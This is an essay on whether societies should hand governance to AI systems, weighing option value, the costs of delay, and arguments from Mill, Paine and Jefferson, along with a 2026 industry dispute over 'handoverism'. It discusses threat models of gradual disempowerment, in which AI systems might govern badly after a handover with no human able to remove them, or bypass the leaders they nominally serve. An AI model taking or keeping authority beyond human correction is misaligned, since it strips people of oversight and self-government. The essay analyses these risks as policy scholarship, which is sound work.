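The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives an example in which the owner of a forest can turn it into farmland now, preserve it for good, or wait. The value of the crops is known, but the forest may or may not contain very valuable genetic information. If the owner waits, clearing the forest is worth 140 either way, while preserving it is worth 320 if it contains the information and only 60 if it doesn't. An owner who waits can therefore choose the more valuable option in either case.

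Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the idea as the difference between two averages. Applied to a handover, it is:

Option value = E[max(H, C)] − max(E[H], E[C])

H is what the future is worth after a handover, C is what it is worth if people keep control, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result for people who find out the truth and then choose the better option. The second is the result for people who must choose now, using only the averages. The difference is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn. As Fisher points out, the difference doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, and it exists only because people learn by waiting.

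### A worked example

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that an irrevocable handover would go well and be worth 100. There is a 30 percent chance that it would be worth only 10, because the AI systems would start to govern badly after a few generations and nobody could stop them. Keeping control is worth 60 in either case. Waiting long enough to find out which case is true would reduce the value of the outcome by 5.

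| Choice | If handover is good (70%) | If handover is bad (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 100 | 10 | 73 |
| Never hand over | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 95 | 55 | 83 |

If the only choices were to hand over control now or never, handing it over now would be better by 13 points. Ignoring any losses from delay, waiting would be worth 88 points, compared with 73 for handing over now. The option value is therefore 15 points, and waiting is the best choice as long as the delay loses less than that.

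A defender of this argument can therefore agree with the critic that a handover would probably go well, and that it would be better on average than keeping humans in charge forever, but still oppose an irrevocable handover today.

In this example, people are uncertain how well AI systems will govern. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to uncertainty about values. People may be confused about what would make the future go well, so he sees "great option value" in preserving and improving their ability to recognize value and steer towards it. He hopes humanity will reach a state with much better judgement, much better global coordination and much more advanced technology, without its values becoming corrupted. Coordination and technology would give people more options, better judgement would help them predict the results, and uncorrupted values would make them more likely to want good results.

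The last of these conditions is a problem in the shaped handover, where AI systems change what people want while people are still deciding how much to rely on those systems.

### When later people choose badly

The figure of 83 is correct only if later people always choose correctly. Rejecting a good handover loses 40 points and accepting a bad one loses 50, so the average loss from a mistake is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43 points. If later people make a mistake with probability e, whether the handover is good or bad, waiting is worth 83 − 43e. Waiting is then worse than handing over now if e is above about 0.23.

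Later people therefore have to be right at least 77 percent of the time. That is only a little better than present people would do by handing over without any investigation, since they have a 70 percent chance of being right. But it is still a real requirement, and people could fail to meet it because they consistently lean one way:

| How later people choose | What waiting is worth |
|---|---|
| Always correctly | 83 |
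| With a 10 percent chance of a mistake | 78.7 |
| By accepting every handover | 68 |
| By refusing every handover | 55 |

If people become so dependent on AI during the delay that they would accept any handover, waiting loses 5 points and achieves nothing. If they are so attached to human control that they would refuse any handover, the result is worse than a permanent ban, because they also lose points on an investigation that they ignore.

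Partial dependence does less to weaken the case for waiting. If people always accept a good handover, waiting is still better than handing over now as long as they reject more than a third of the bad ones. On these numbers, AI would have to distort people's judgement very badly before giving up control at once became the better choice.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises a more general worry, in the context of extinction, that people in the worst futures are unlikely to be able or motivated to reflect and change course. The post quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, who expect most of the harm in bad futures to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people could today. It also quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who argues that if careful and altruistic people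 control the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes.

These writers worry mainly about futures with enormous suffering, so their conclusions don't transfer directly to a comfortable society. But the example society has a similar problem. People with independent newspapers and experience of governing would judge a proposed handover well, but they are also the least likely to drift into a bad one. A country that already depends heavily on AI advice needs a sound later decision more and is less likely to make one.

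A reader of the post adds that keeping options open works best when the options are one's own. The reader remarks that it wouldn't be very reassuring if AI systems that cared only about making paperclips first spent a long time reflecting on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. Someone who keeps control for the sake of later generations has to accept that those generations may use it to choose AI government. If that person would see any such choice as proof of corruption, their real aim is human control, and option value is at most a small part of the reason.

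### Learning by trying

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher's original result concerned cases where information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops a piece of land. A country may not be able to learn about AI government this way. It could test the systems on old budgets, but it might not find out how they govern over many years until it lets them govern. If it only waits, it may forgo the benefits of acting sooner and learn very little.

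One alternative is a revocable handover, in which a country lets AI systems govern and takes control back if they govern badly. Suppose a failed trial leaves the country with a future worth 50 instead of 60. If the country can rely on itself to take control back, the trial is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85, slightly more than the 83 from waiting.

But people might not take control back when they should. If they take it back in a bad case with probability u, and otherwise end up with 10, the trial is worth 73 + 12u. It is better than waiting only if u is above about 83 percent. If u is zero, the trial is worth 73, the same as an irrevocable handover, so the power to take control back is no safeguard if people would never use it when they should.

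A third possibility is that a few regions try AI government while the rest carry on as before, as in the debated handover. The rest can then learn from the results without depending on the systems. The people who run the trial bear most of the risk, so their consent matters.

### The cost of delay

The example sets the loss from delay at 5, but it could be much higher. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might cure diseases and reverse aging. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

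In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it succeeds and keeps their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases their life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. Some delay is then often worthwhile, but usually less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high and research is slow. People don't need to wait long if safety improves very quickly, and they gain little by waiting if it hardly improves at all. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

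The model counts only the interests of people who already exist. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom says he wouldn't defend this as the correct view all things considered. The deaths also count against delaying a *handover* only if the cures depend on the handover. A country could use AI to develop medicines while its parliament still wrote the budgets. But if patients could get the medicines years earlier by letting AI systems run the hospitals and approve new drugs, keeping humans in charge of those decisions would lead to more deaths. In the worked example, if the loss from delay is 20 instead of 5, waiting is worth only 68, and handing over now is better.

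*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* objects to accepting large losses now for the sake of the very distant future. People rarely reason this way about housing, surgery or war, because they know how hard it is to predict effects so far ahead. Option value partly avoids this objection, since we can expect people to know more in twenty years without predicting the distant future. But we would still have to estimate how much more they will know, and weigh that against the deaths from waiting, which we can predict fairly well.

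### Keeping control can close options too

The asymmetry argument assumes that people who keep control can always hand it over later, but they may not get the chance. The OECD describes a similar difficulty with climate policy. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it couldn't recover, but the warming that happens in the meantime may also be irreversible.

A country that keeps human control might lose a war that AI systems would have prevented, or fall so far behind its rivals that they decide its future. Suppose waiting risks a disaster that an immediate handover would have avoided, and that this disaster would leave the future worth nothing. In the worked example, a disaster risk of about 11 percent is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting, since 0.89 × 88 − 5 is about 73.

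Bostrom's earlier paper compares humanity's position to that of a rocket in midair. The rocket could save fuel by burning just enough to hover, but it would eventually run out and crash. Bostrom thinks humanity's position is similarly temporary and that we shouldn't simply try to stay where we are. He also notes that global coordination strong enough to monitor everyone would create serious risks of its own, including permanent repression. These risks matter if the only way to make every country wait is to give some authority that kind of power.

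These points don't refute the asymmetry argument, but they make it a comparison of risks rather than an argument from principle. Whether keeping control leaves more options open depends on how dangerous delaying the handover is and how reversible the handover would be.

### Who decides what the numbers are?

In the worked example, a bad handover scores 10. A critic can ask who assigned that score. If it reflects how people today imagine they would feel without a say in government, the objection from imposed values applies to the score as much as to the original judgement.

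Suppose the critic thinks that a handover is worth 90 even in the supposedly bad case, because the citizens would still be content. Handing over now is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 97. People who waited would choose the handover whatever they learned, so waiting would only lose them 5 points. Now suppose a defender of self-government scores the two cases at 40 and 10, because no amount of good government could make up for losing control. The defender would never choose a handover, so waiting is pointless for them too, and permanent refusal is best.

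The option value is zero for both, because nothing they could learn during the delay would change either one's mind. The argument applies only to people who are unsure and think they could learn something that would change their decision. The OECD likewise says that ignorance nobody can resolve gives no reason to delay. People can learn whether AI systems keep their promises by watching them over many years. It is less clear how observation could show whether self-government is good for its own sake, although people might learn something from the kind of argument Taylor describes.

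The argument is therefore more convincing if a bad handover is one that the citizens would hate. For example, the systems might govern well for sixty years, and then incomes collapse and nobody can remove them. But this risk is a reason to want security rather than a say in government, as it was for the citizen who only wants her comfortable life to continue.

Research on real forests also suggests that option value may not decide the matter. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty about the value of forests justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. A country considering a handover might likewise find that its decision depends mostly on how much self-government is worth.

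### A catastrophe or a reason for caution?

In the worked example, an irrevocable handover today is worth 73 points on average, 10 fewer than waiting, so it is a mistake. But keeping control forever is worth only 60, and in seven cases out of ten the handover leads to the best result available. People can be reckless without causing a catastrophe, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. Option value is a reason not to hand over control irrevocably before learning more, but it doesn't show that the people who live with the result have suffered a catastrophe.

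Bostrom's 2012 paper offers a way to close part of this gap. He is willing to count an event as an existential risk if we know what will happen and reasonably judge that it *might* be existentially bad, even if it would in fact be fine. His example is an event whose only effect is to reduce biodiversity. If we don't know whether biodiversity is valuable in itself, but are sure that losing it wouldn't be good, we have a reason to prevent the loss. The example society is a harder case, because the handover may also do a great deal of good. More importantly, this reasoning could justify calling an irrevocable handover an existential risk, but it doesn't establish whether the example society is an existential catastrophe.

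Whether "catastrophe" is a useful category here also depends on how the possible futures are distributed. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are mostly either very good or very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls a precise version of this claim Dichotomy and argues against it. If Dichotomy were true, we could sort an irrevocable handover into one group or the other. The paper considers three reasons for believing it and finds none of them convincing. They also give conflicting verdicts on the example society:

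- Societies might converge on something close to the best possible form once they are good enough. The example society would then be fine if it were still able to improve. But the paper points out that a dictator could refuse to listen to any moral argument, and AI systems with fixed goals might be just as closed to persuasion.
- There might be an upper limit on how good a future can be, low enough that many pleasant futures come close to it. The paper imagines a "common-sense utopia" of happy, free people living in peace and enjoying great technological progress. The example society might have most of this, and would then be near the limit whether or not its people governed themselves.
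- The best possible use of resources might be vastly better than almost any other use. The example society would then be nearly worthless, but so would a self-governing society, unless its people eventually discovered that best use and chose it.

The paper argues that the real range of futures is probably continuous. Different groups may control different shares of the world's resources and use them well or badly, so the total value could fall almost anywhere between the extremes. For instance, if some countries gave up control and others kept it, humanity might lose only part of the value of self-government.

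On this view, the permanent loss of self-government could be serious without being a catastrophe. The paper illustrates this with a choice about whether to form a strong world government. The government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would make the future permanently 5 percent less valuable, because people would live under more authoritarian control and with less cultural and moral diversity. If survival without the world government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Someone who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe would choose the world government, which is the worse option.

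An irrevocable handover to AI could present the same choice if the systems prevented every attack but left people no say in how they are governed. If self-government is worth even 5 percent of the future's value, losing it forever would be worse than a 1 percent risk of extinction. Someone who accepted these numbers could work hard to prevent the handover while agreeing with the critic that a future that keeps 95 percent of its value is not a catastrophe.

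## May people now restrict handovers that later generations would accept?

Preventing an irrevocable handover requires stopping somebody from carrying it out. Merely judging contented people to be badly off isn't paternalism on Dworkin's definition, but a law against handovers interferes with people, and some of them will say they are entitled to decide how they are governed.

Suppose in the first decade, the example society's parliament debates a bill that would forbid giving AI systems any authority a later parliament couldn't take back. Ministers could still use budgets drafted by the systems. At this point, 90% of citizens want a say in government. The other 10% would like to hand over control permanently and never think about politics again.

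### Whom would the law bind?

The law would stop those ten from getting what they want. If parliament passes it because it thinks self-government is good for them, that is paternalism. But parliament could instead pass it to protect the other ninety. The country has one budget and one set of laws, so the ten can't give up their share of control without the ninety losing theirs too.

John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Sunstein (2013) begins *The Storrs Lectures* with this passage. Protecting the ninety from the ten is consistent with Mill's principle, just as we can stop a tenant from selling the whole building without doubting that he knows what is good for him.

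A large majority could also favor the handover. Majorities often overrule minorities, on budgets for example, and the losers accept this largely because they can try again at the next election. They can't do so after an irrevocable handover, so here too, a law that protects the minority prevents harm to others.

Private decisions are harder to classify. A woman who lets an AI system choose her investments, or asks it how to vote, mostly affects herself. Yet Chin and colleagues expect humanity to lose control largely through many small acts of delegation, each of them sensible. A government might restrict such acts for the same reason it restricts antibiotics, where one unnecessary prescription does little harm but millions breed resistant bacteria. In *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, Sunstein (2017) describes even the argument from autonomy as having exceptions for harm to others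 and for "some kind of collective action problem". But a law that protects parliament's power to take decisions back would intrude on people's daily lives much less than a law against asking a machine how to vote, and it would prevent the most serious part of the loss.

Three in a hundred of the descendants still want a say in the sixtieth year, although the critic says they wouldn't mind. In a country of fifty million, that is one and a half million people who want a say, can't get one and never agreed to give it up. Some people in a self-governing country would likewise prefer AI government, but they could campaign for it.

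The critic can stipulate that every descendant will be content. People in the first decade could hardly know this, and a man who sells his neighbor's car without asking isn't justified because the neighbor turns out not to want it. But suppose they did know. Then, unless self-government is good for people who don't want it, the handover would not harm the descendants, and restricting it for their sake would be paternalistic. The law would have to be justified by the interests of living people who object to the handover. In the first decade that is most of the population, so the law would still have a good justification, but one that had little to do with the distant future.

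The non-identity problem doesn't strengthen the critic's case. If a handover can't make later people worse off, because they would not have existed without it, then a ban passed before they were conceived can't make them worse off either. They could complain only that the ban still applied to them as adults, and they could repeal it if it allowed for repeal.

### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

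In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill notes that in England, as in most other countries he thought civilized, a contract by which people sold themselves into slavery would be void. This looks like an exception to his principle, since the person agrees and may harm nobody else. Mill answers that we leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty. Someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Mill concludes that freedom doesn't include being "free not to be free".

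Mill's argument does not depend on how the master behaves. A contract with a kind master would be just as void, so the argument still applies even if the AI systems govern well.

But slaves give up control over nearly everything they do, whereas the citizens of the example society may still choose their work, their friends and where they live. They lose their share in collective decisions. Countries have sometimes given up much of that share, and few people would call that slavery. In 1707, for example, the Scottish parliament voted to merge with England's. Scots kept some seats in the new parliament at Westminster, which could create a Scottish parliament again and did so in the 1990s. Mill's reasoning applies much better to a handover that leaves people with no such way to regain control.

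A handover is worse than Mill's slavery contract in another respect, because the person who signs the contract gives away only his own liberty, while the generation that hands over control also gives away its grandchildren's. Anyone who would forbid the contract therefore has even more reason to forbid the handover.

Critics have doubted that Mill's argument avoids paternalism. In a 1972 essay, Gerald Dworkin read the passage as supporting a narrow kind of paternalism, which limits people's freedom now to preserve more of it for them later. If he is right, a law against irrevocable handovers is mildly paternalistic towards the ten citizens who want one, but parliament can still defend it as protecting everyone else.

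Mill's solution also wouldn't work for an irrevocable handover. He says only that the law should refuse to *enforce* the contract. This is attractive because a man who wants to obey a master can go on doing so for as long as he likes, and if he changes his mind, the courts won't send him back. But the solution works only if humans still control the courts and police. After the handover they wouldn't, so a later refusal to enforce the arrangement would have no effect. Parliament would have to prevent the handover in advance.

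### Choosing not to choose

The critic has a good reply in Sunstein's argument that making people choose for themselves can be paternalistic, though many people think it is the opposite. Sunstein writes that nanny states forbid choosing, but "they also forbid the choice not to choose". Some people would rather not choose. They may be busy, think that a specialist would do better, or not want to be responsible if things go wrong. Someone who makes them choose anyway, because choosing is supposed to be good for them, is overriding their judgement about their own lives.

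Sunstein's examples include Jones, who expects to choose a bad retirement plan and would rather have a default that a specialist picked. If we respect people's choices because they know their own interests best, we should respect this one too. People may be unusually good at deciding when not to decide, since they tend to be overconfident and spend too long trying to make exactly the right choice. Sunstein (2017) adds in *Forcing People To Choose Is Paternalistic* that people have limited mental bandwidth, and that forcing them to choose may violate Mill's harm principle.

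The citizens of the example society have a similar complaint against some ways of defending human control. A country could require parliament to write every budget without help, or fine citizens who didn't vote in a monthly referendum. If its reason was that taking part in politics makes people better, these rules would be what Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism.

The bill before parliament, by contrast, requires only that people be able to take the budget back. Nobody would have to write a budget or even think about one. Jones could presumably change his retirement plan next year, so respecting his choice not to choose doesn't mean making it permanent. Sunstein also allows for an exception where a choice not to choose "counts as some kind of alienation of freedom", which is very close to Mill's reason for voiding the slave contract.

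Keeping the power to choose still burdens people who don't want it. They pay taxes to train officials they hope never to need. They also remain partly responsible for what the AI systems do, because they could have stopped it, and they may want a handover precisely to be free of that responsibility.

People sometimes have good reasons to prevent themselves from making certain choices later. A parliament that can take back control of the budget may do so just before an election, to pay for tax cuts that the country can't afford. Governments made central banks independent largely because of temptations like this. But a parliament can usually change a central bank's mandate by passing a law, and the delay and publicity are often enough to discourage it from doing so. A country could likewise require a year's notice before parliament takes back the budget, which would protect against a rash decision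 without making the handover permanent.

### Governing from beyond the grave

A ban on handovers also binds later generations, who had no part in passing it. Thomas Paine objected to this kind of binding in *Rights of Man* (1791). Edmund Burke had relied on a declaration of 1689 in which the English parliament submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine replied that no generation owns the generations that follow, and called governing beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies".

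Paine accepted that laws can outlast their authors, because a law that people could repeal and don't continues with the consent of the living. By that standard, a repealable ban on handovers is unobjectionable, since citizens in the sixtieth year can vote it down and consent to it if they leave it in place.

An irrevocable handover would bind later generations, which Paine thought no parliament had the right to do. It would also bind them more effectively than any parliament of his time could. The declaration of 1689 had force in 1791 only because living judges, soldiers and taxpayers went along with it. AI systems that ran the ministries could carry out a decision made in the first decade whether or not anyone alive agreed with it.

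Thomas Jefferson took a stricter view in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but must not burden the next. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. He rejected the reply that people can always repeal a law they dislike, because factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and representation is unequal, so a law can survive for years after most people have stopped wanting it.

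This is a fair criticism of a repealable ban. Companies that benefited from the ban might pay to keep it, and citizens who wanted AI government would have to overcome them. If the ban expired every 19 years, parliament would have to vote on it again in years 19, 38 and 57. By year 57, hardly anyone in the example society wants a say, so the ban would probably lapse. A defender of human control who accepts Jefferson's argument has to accept that result.

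Madison's reply of February 1790 is more useful to supporters of a handover. He pointed out that one generation's debts may pay for things that benefit the next, such as winning a war of independence, and that the beneficiaries can reasonably be asked to share the cost. Supporters could argue that a good AI government would also benefit later generations, who would give up control in return. But later generations can pay off a debt, while an irrevocable handover would deprive them of control permanently, even if the AI government turned out to be worthless.

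A repealable ban binds later generations much less than an irrevocable handover does, and an expiring ban binds them even less. The comparison changes if keeping control for now carries a large risk of war or other disaster, since later people couldn't undo a disaster either.

### Davidson's case for handing over

Tom Davidson, who works on the risk of small groups using AI to seize power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that it could be "a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI", meaning roughly AI that reliably acts in people's interests. He argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that better decision-makers might increase people's effective control over events. He expects future AI systems to see leaving big decisions to humans as we would see leaving them to a ten-year-old, or at least thinks this would be a reasonable view.

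Opponents of paternalism usually object to the comparison with a child, which here supports the handover. A citizen who thinks adults should run their own affairs can reply that being less capable than someone else doesn't make her a child. But Davidson's argument doesn't depend on the comparison. If machines would prevent more deaths and wars than elected governments, then refusing their help harms people, including some who would have voted for the handover.

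Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that Davidson should say whom the systems are aligned to. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, people in office will end up approving whatever the systems produce. If they serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship. Kulveit also doubts that formal authority will continue to carry real power. The British tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers gradually and peacefully, since one was executed and another was deposed.

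Davidson's other arguments give little support to an *irrevocable* handover. He thinks gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a sudden takeover because people will see it happening and can respond as problems appear. When Kulveit suggests that AI systems might serve the state while bypassing its leaders, Davidson asks why those leaders wouldn't notice and adjust the systems' goals. Both arguments assume people can still make changes. Davidson could therefore support the bill in the example society's parliament while wanting ministers to delegate much faster.

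### The dispute of November 2026

Some people in the AI industry seem to have accepted a handover without much argument about whether it should be revocable. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 that there was a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI would take over the direction of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thinks people share this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. His essay version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), presents these views as his own and not OpenAI's.

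In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting people in San Francisco who regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, and at what point most of humanity would consent. The debated handover gives one possible answer, a vote after years of open argument and trials, but this would supply only the consent of the people who voted.

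Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this to people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over control to using self-driving cars, which they say people should do once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

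The comparison is partly right, but the passenger in a self-driving car chooses where to go. She can also sell the car if she stops trusting it, and her neighbor doesn't have to buy one.

Executives at other companies were already distancing themselves from this view. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. The Axios article also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

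Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called handing governance to AI a terrible idea, but had mixed views about letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the two men's stated positions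 are close.

Observers disagree about how to read the reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that it matches Amodei's earlier public statements, but thinks that any company's only workable alternative to a handover is not building superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by others at Anthropic.

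Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance is sensible, and the bill in the example society would permit all three of his tasks. But the distinction is hard to apply to a gradual change. Drafting a budget is a task. By the third decade, parliament still votes on every draft but seldom amends one, so drafting has become most of the work of governing without anyone deciding that it should. An official who checked every year whether the systems were only doing a task could conclude each time that they were.

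### What the companies have proposed

Five days after the Axios report, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that AI should "maximize human empowerment". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't.

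The objections mostly don't apply to a limit of this kind, because it binds companies, whose products affect everyone, and later people can relax it. But it may not cover the example society, because it restricts how capable AI systems are, not how much authority people give them. A country whose AI systems were well below any threshold could still stop governing itself if those systems wrote better budgets than its ministers did.

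*Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), another statement of Ball's personal views, comes closer to this problem. It warns that people can be heading toward disempowerment even if they still vote. Ball wants human institutions to keep the leading role in directing world affairs, "even if they have to evolve in ways that may seem alien", and wants any collective restrictions to be as narrow and modest as possible. These two aims can conflict, since a country might have to restrict a lot of delegation to keep its institutions in charge.

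Companies' documents on how they want their models to behave also address human control. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes between widening what AI systems may do as trust in them grows and giving them high-stakes power that nobody could take back. It calls for extreme caution about giving them such power and says Anthropic wants to avoid doing so for now wherever possible. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganized in October 2026, lists human agency among five values and keeps models subject to human oversight, but its foundation is faithfulness to what people intend. That foundation could conflict with human agency and oversight if a user, or a whole country, sincerely intends to stop deciding things.

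Instructions to a model can prevent it from seizing power or helping someone else to. They are less effective at preventing people from freely giving it power, which is the only kind of transfer that happens in the example society.

### Which restrictions survive the objections?

A country that wants to avoid an unregretted loss of control has several possible measures, which differ in how much they bind people:

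| Measure | What it prevents | How later people can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Nothing | They can ignore it |
| Revocable delegation only | Handing over control for good | By an ordinary vote |
| Expiry dates | AI authority that continues without a fresh decision | By renewing the authority or abolishing the expiry rule |
| Supermajority rules | A handover that only a small majority wants | By a larger majority |
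| Permanent ban | Any handover, however good | They can't do so lawfully |

**Public information** would include how often parliament amends the systems' budgets, what happens when it does, and how other regions are faring without AI government. Sunstein's Storrs Lectures recommend disclosure, warnings and default rules as the usual response to people's mistakes, at least where nobody else is harmed. Public information takes no options away, so it withstands all three objections. It may achieve little in the shaped handover, where most people would read it in newspapers that AI systems write.

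**Allowing only revocable delegation** is the measure in the bill. It restricts only the choice to take the decision away from everyone else, and it lets people benefit from AI government for as long as they want. Like the asymmetry argument, it doesn't favor the status quo, since it would equally rule out a permanent return to human rule. For people to be able to use their right to take back control, the country would have to keep training officials. It might also have them write a budget without AI every few years, as pilots practice landing without the autopilot.

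**Expiry dates** go a little further. If the systems' authority over the budget lapsed every ten years unless parliament renewed it, somebody would have to decide whether to keep it. This is a mild form of required choice, but it falls on members of parliament, who chose a job that involves making such decisions. Jefferson's argument supports expiry dates, provided that the restrictions on AI expire too.

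Supermajority rules offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose that everyone in the example society who doesn't want a say would vote for an irrevocable handover. Their share rises from 10 percent at the start to 40 percent in the thirtieth year and 97 percent in the sixtieth. If it rises steadily between those dates, a simple majority would approve the handover in about the thirty-fifth year and a two-thirds majority about nine years later. A supermajority rule also favors the status quo, which is hard to justify for a handover that people could reverse by the same vote. The extra caution is reasonable for an irrevocable handover, but even a unanimous vote can't supply the consent of people who haven't been born.

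Germany's history shows how supermajority requirements and expiry dates can both fail. In March 1933 the Reichstag gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it. The vote was 444 to 94, more than the necessary two-thirds, after the government had arrested or driven out the Communist members and intimidated others. The act was due to expire after four years, but by then the Reichstag renewed it without opposition. The example society involves no violence, but its parliament might also renew the systems' authority, out of habit, because the people who would have objected are gone.

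A permanent ban on all handovers does not withstand the objections. Like an irrevocable handover, it imposes one generation's opinion on every later one, so Paine's complaint fully applies to it.

A narrower permanent rule, which forbids only irrevocable handovers, is harder to dismiss. If the rule were not permanent, one generation could repeal it, hand over control and bind everyone who came afterwards. Germany's postwar constitution deals with a similar danger by forbidding any amendment that would abolish democracy, although another article lets the German people replace the constitution with one they freely adopt. A country could protect its law against irrevocable handovers in the same way. Later generations could then delegate as much as they liked, provided their successors could reverse the decision.

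Mill's reasoning supports such a rule, which restricts later people much less than a general ban would. But the rule could still do harm. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson considers rival countries that could make reliable promises to each other only by giving AI systems full control of their armed forces. If a lasting peace ever depended on an arrangement that neither side could cancel, the rule would forbid that arrangement, and people who had never voted for the rule might die in the resulting war.
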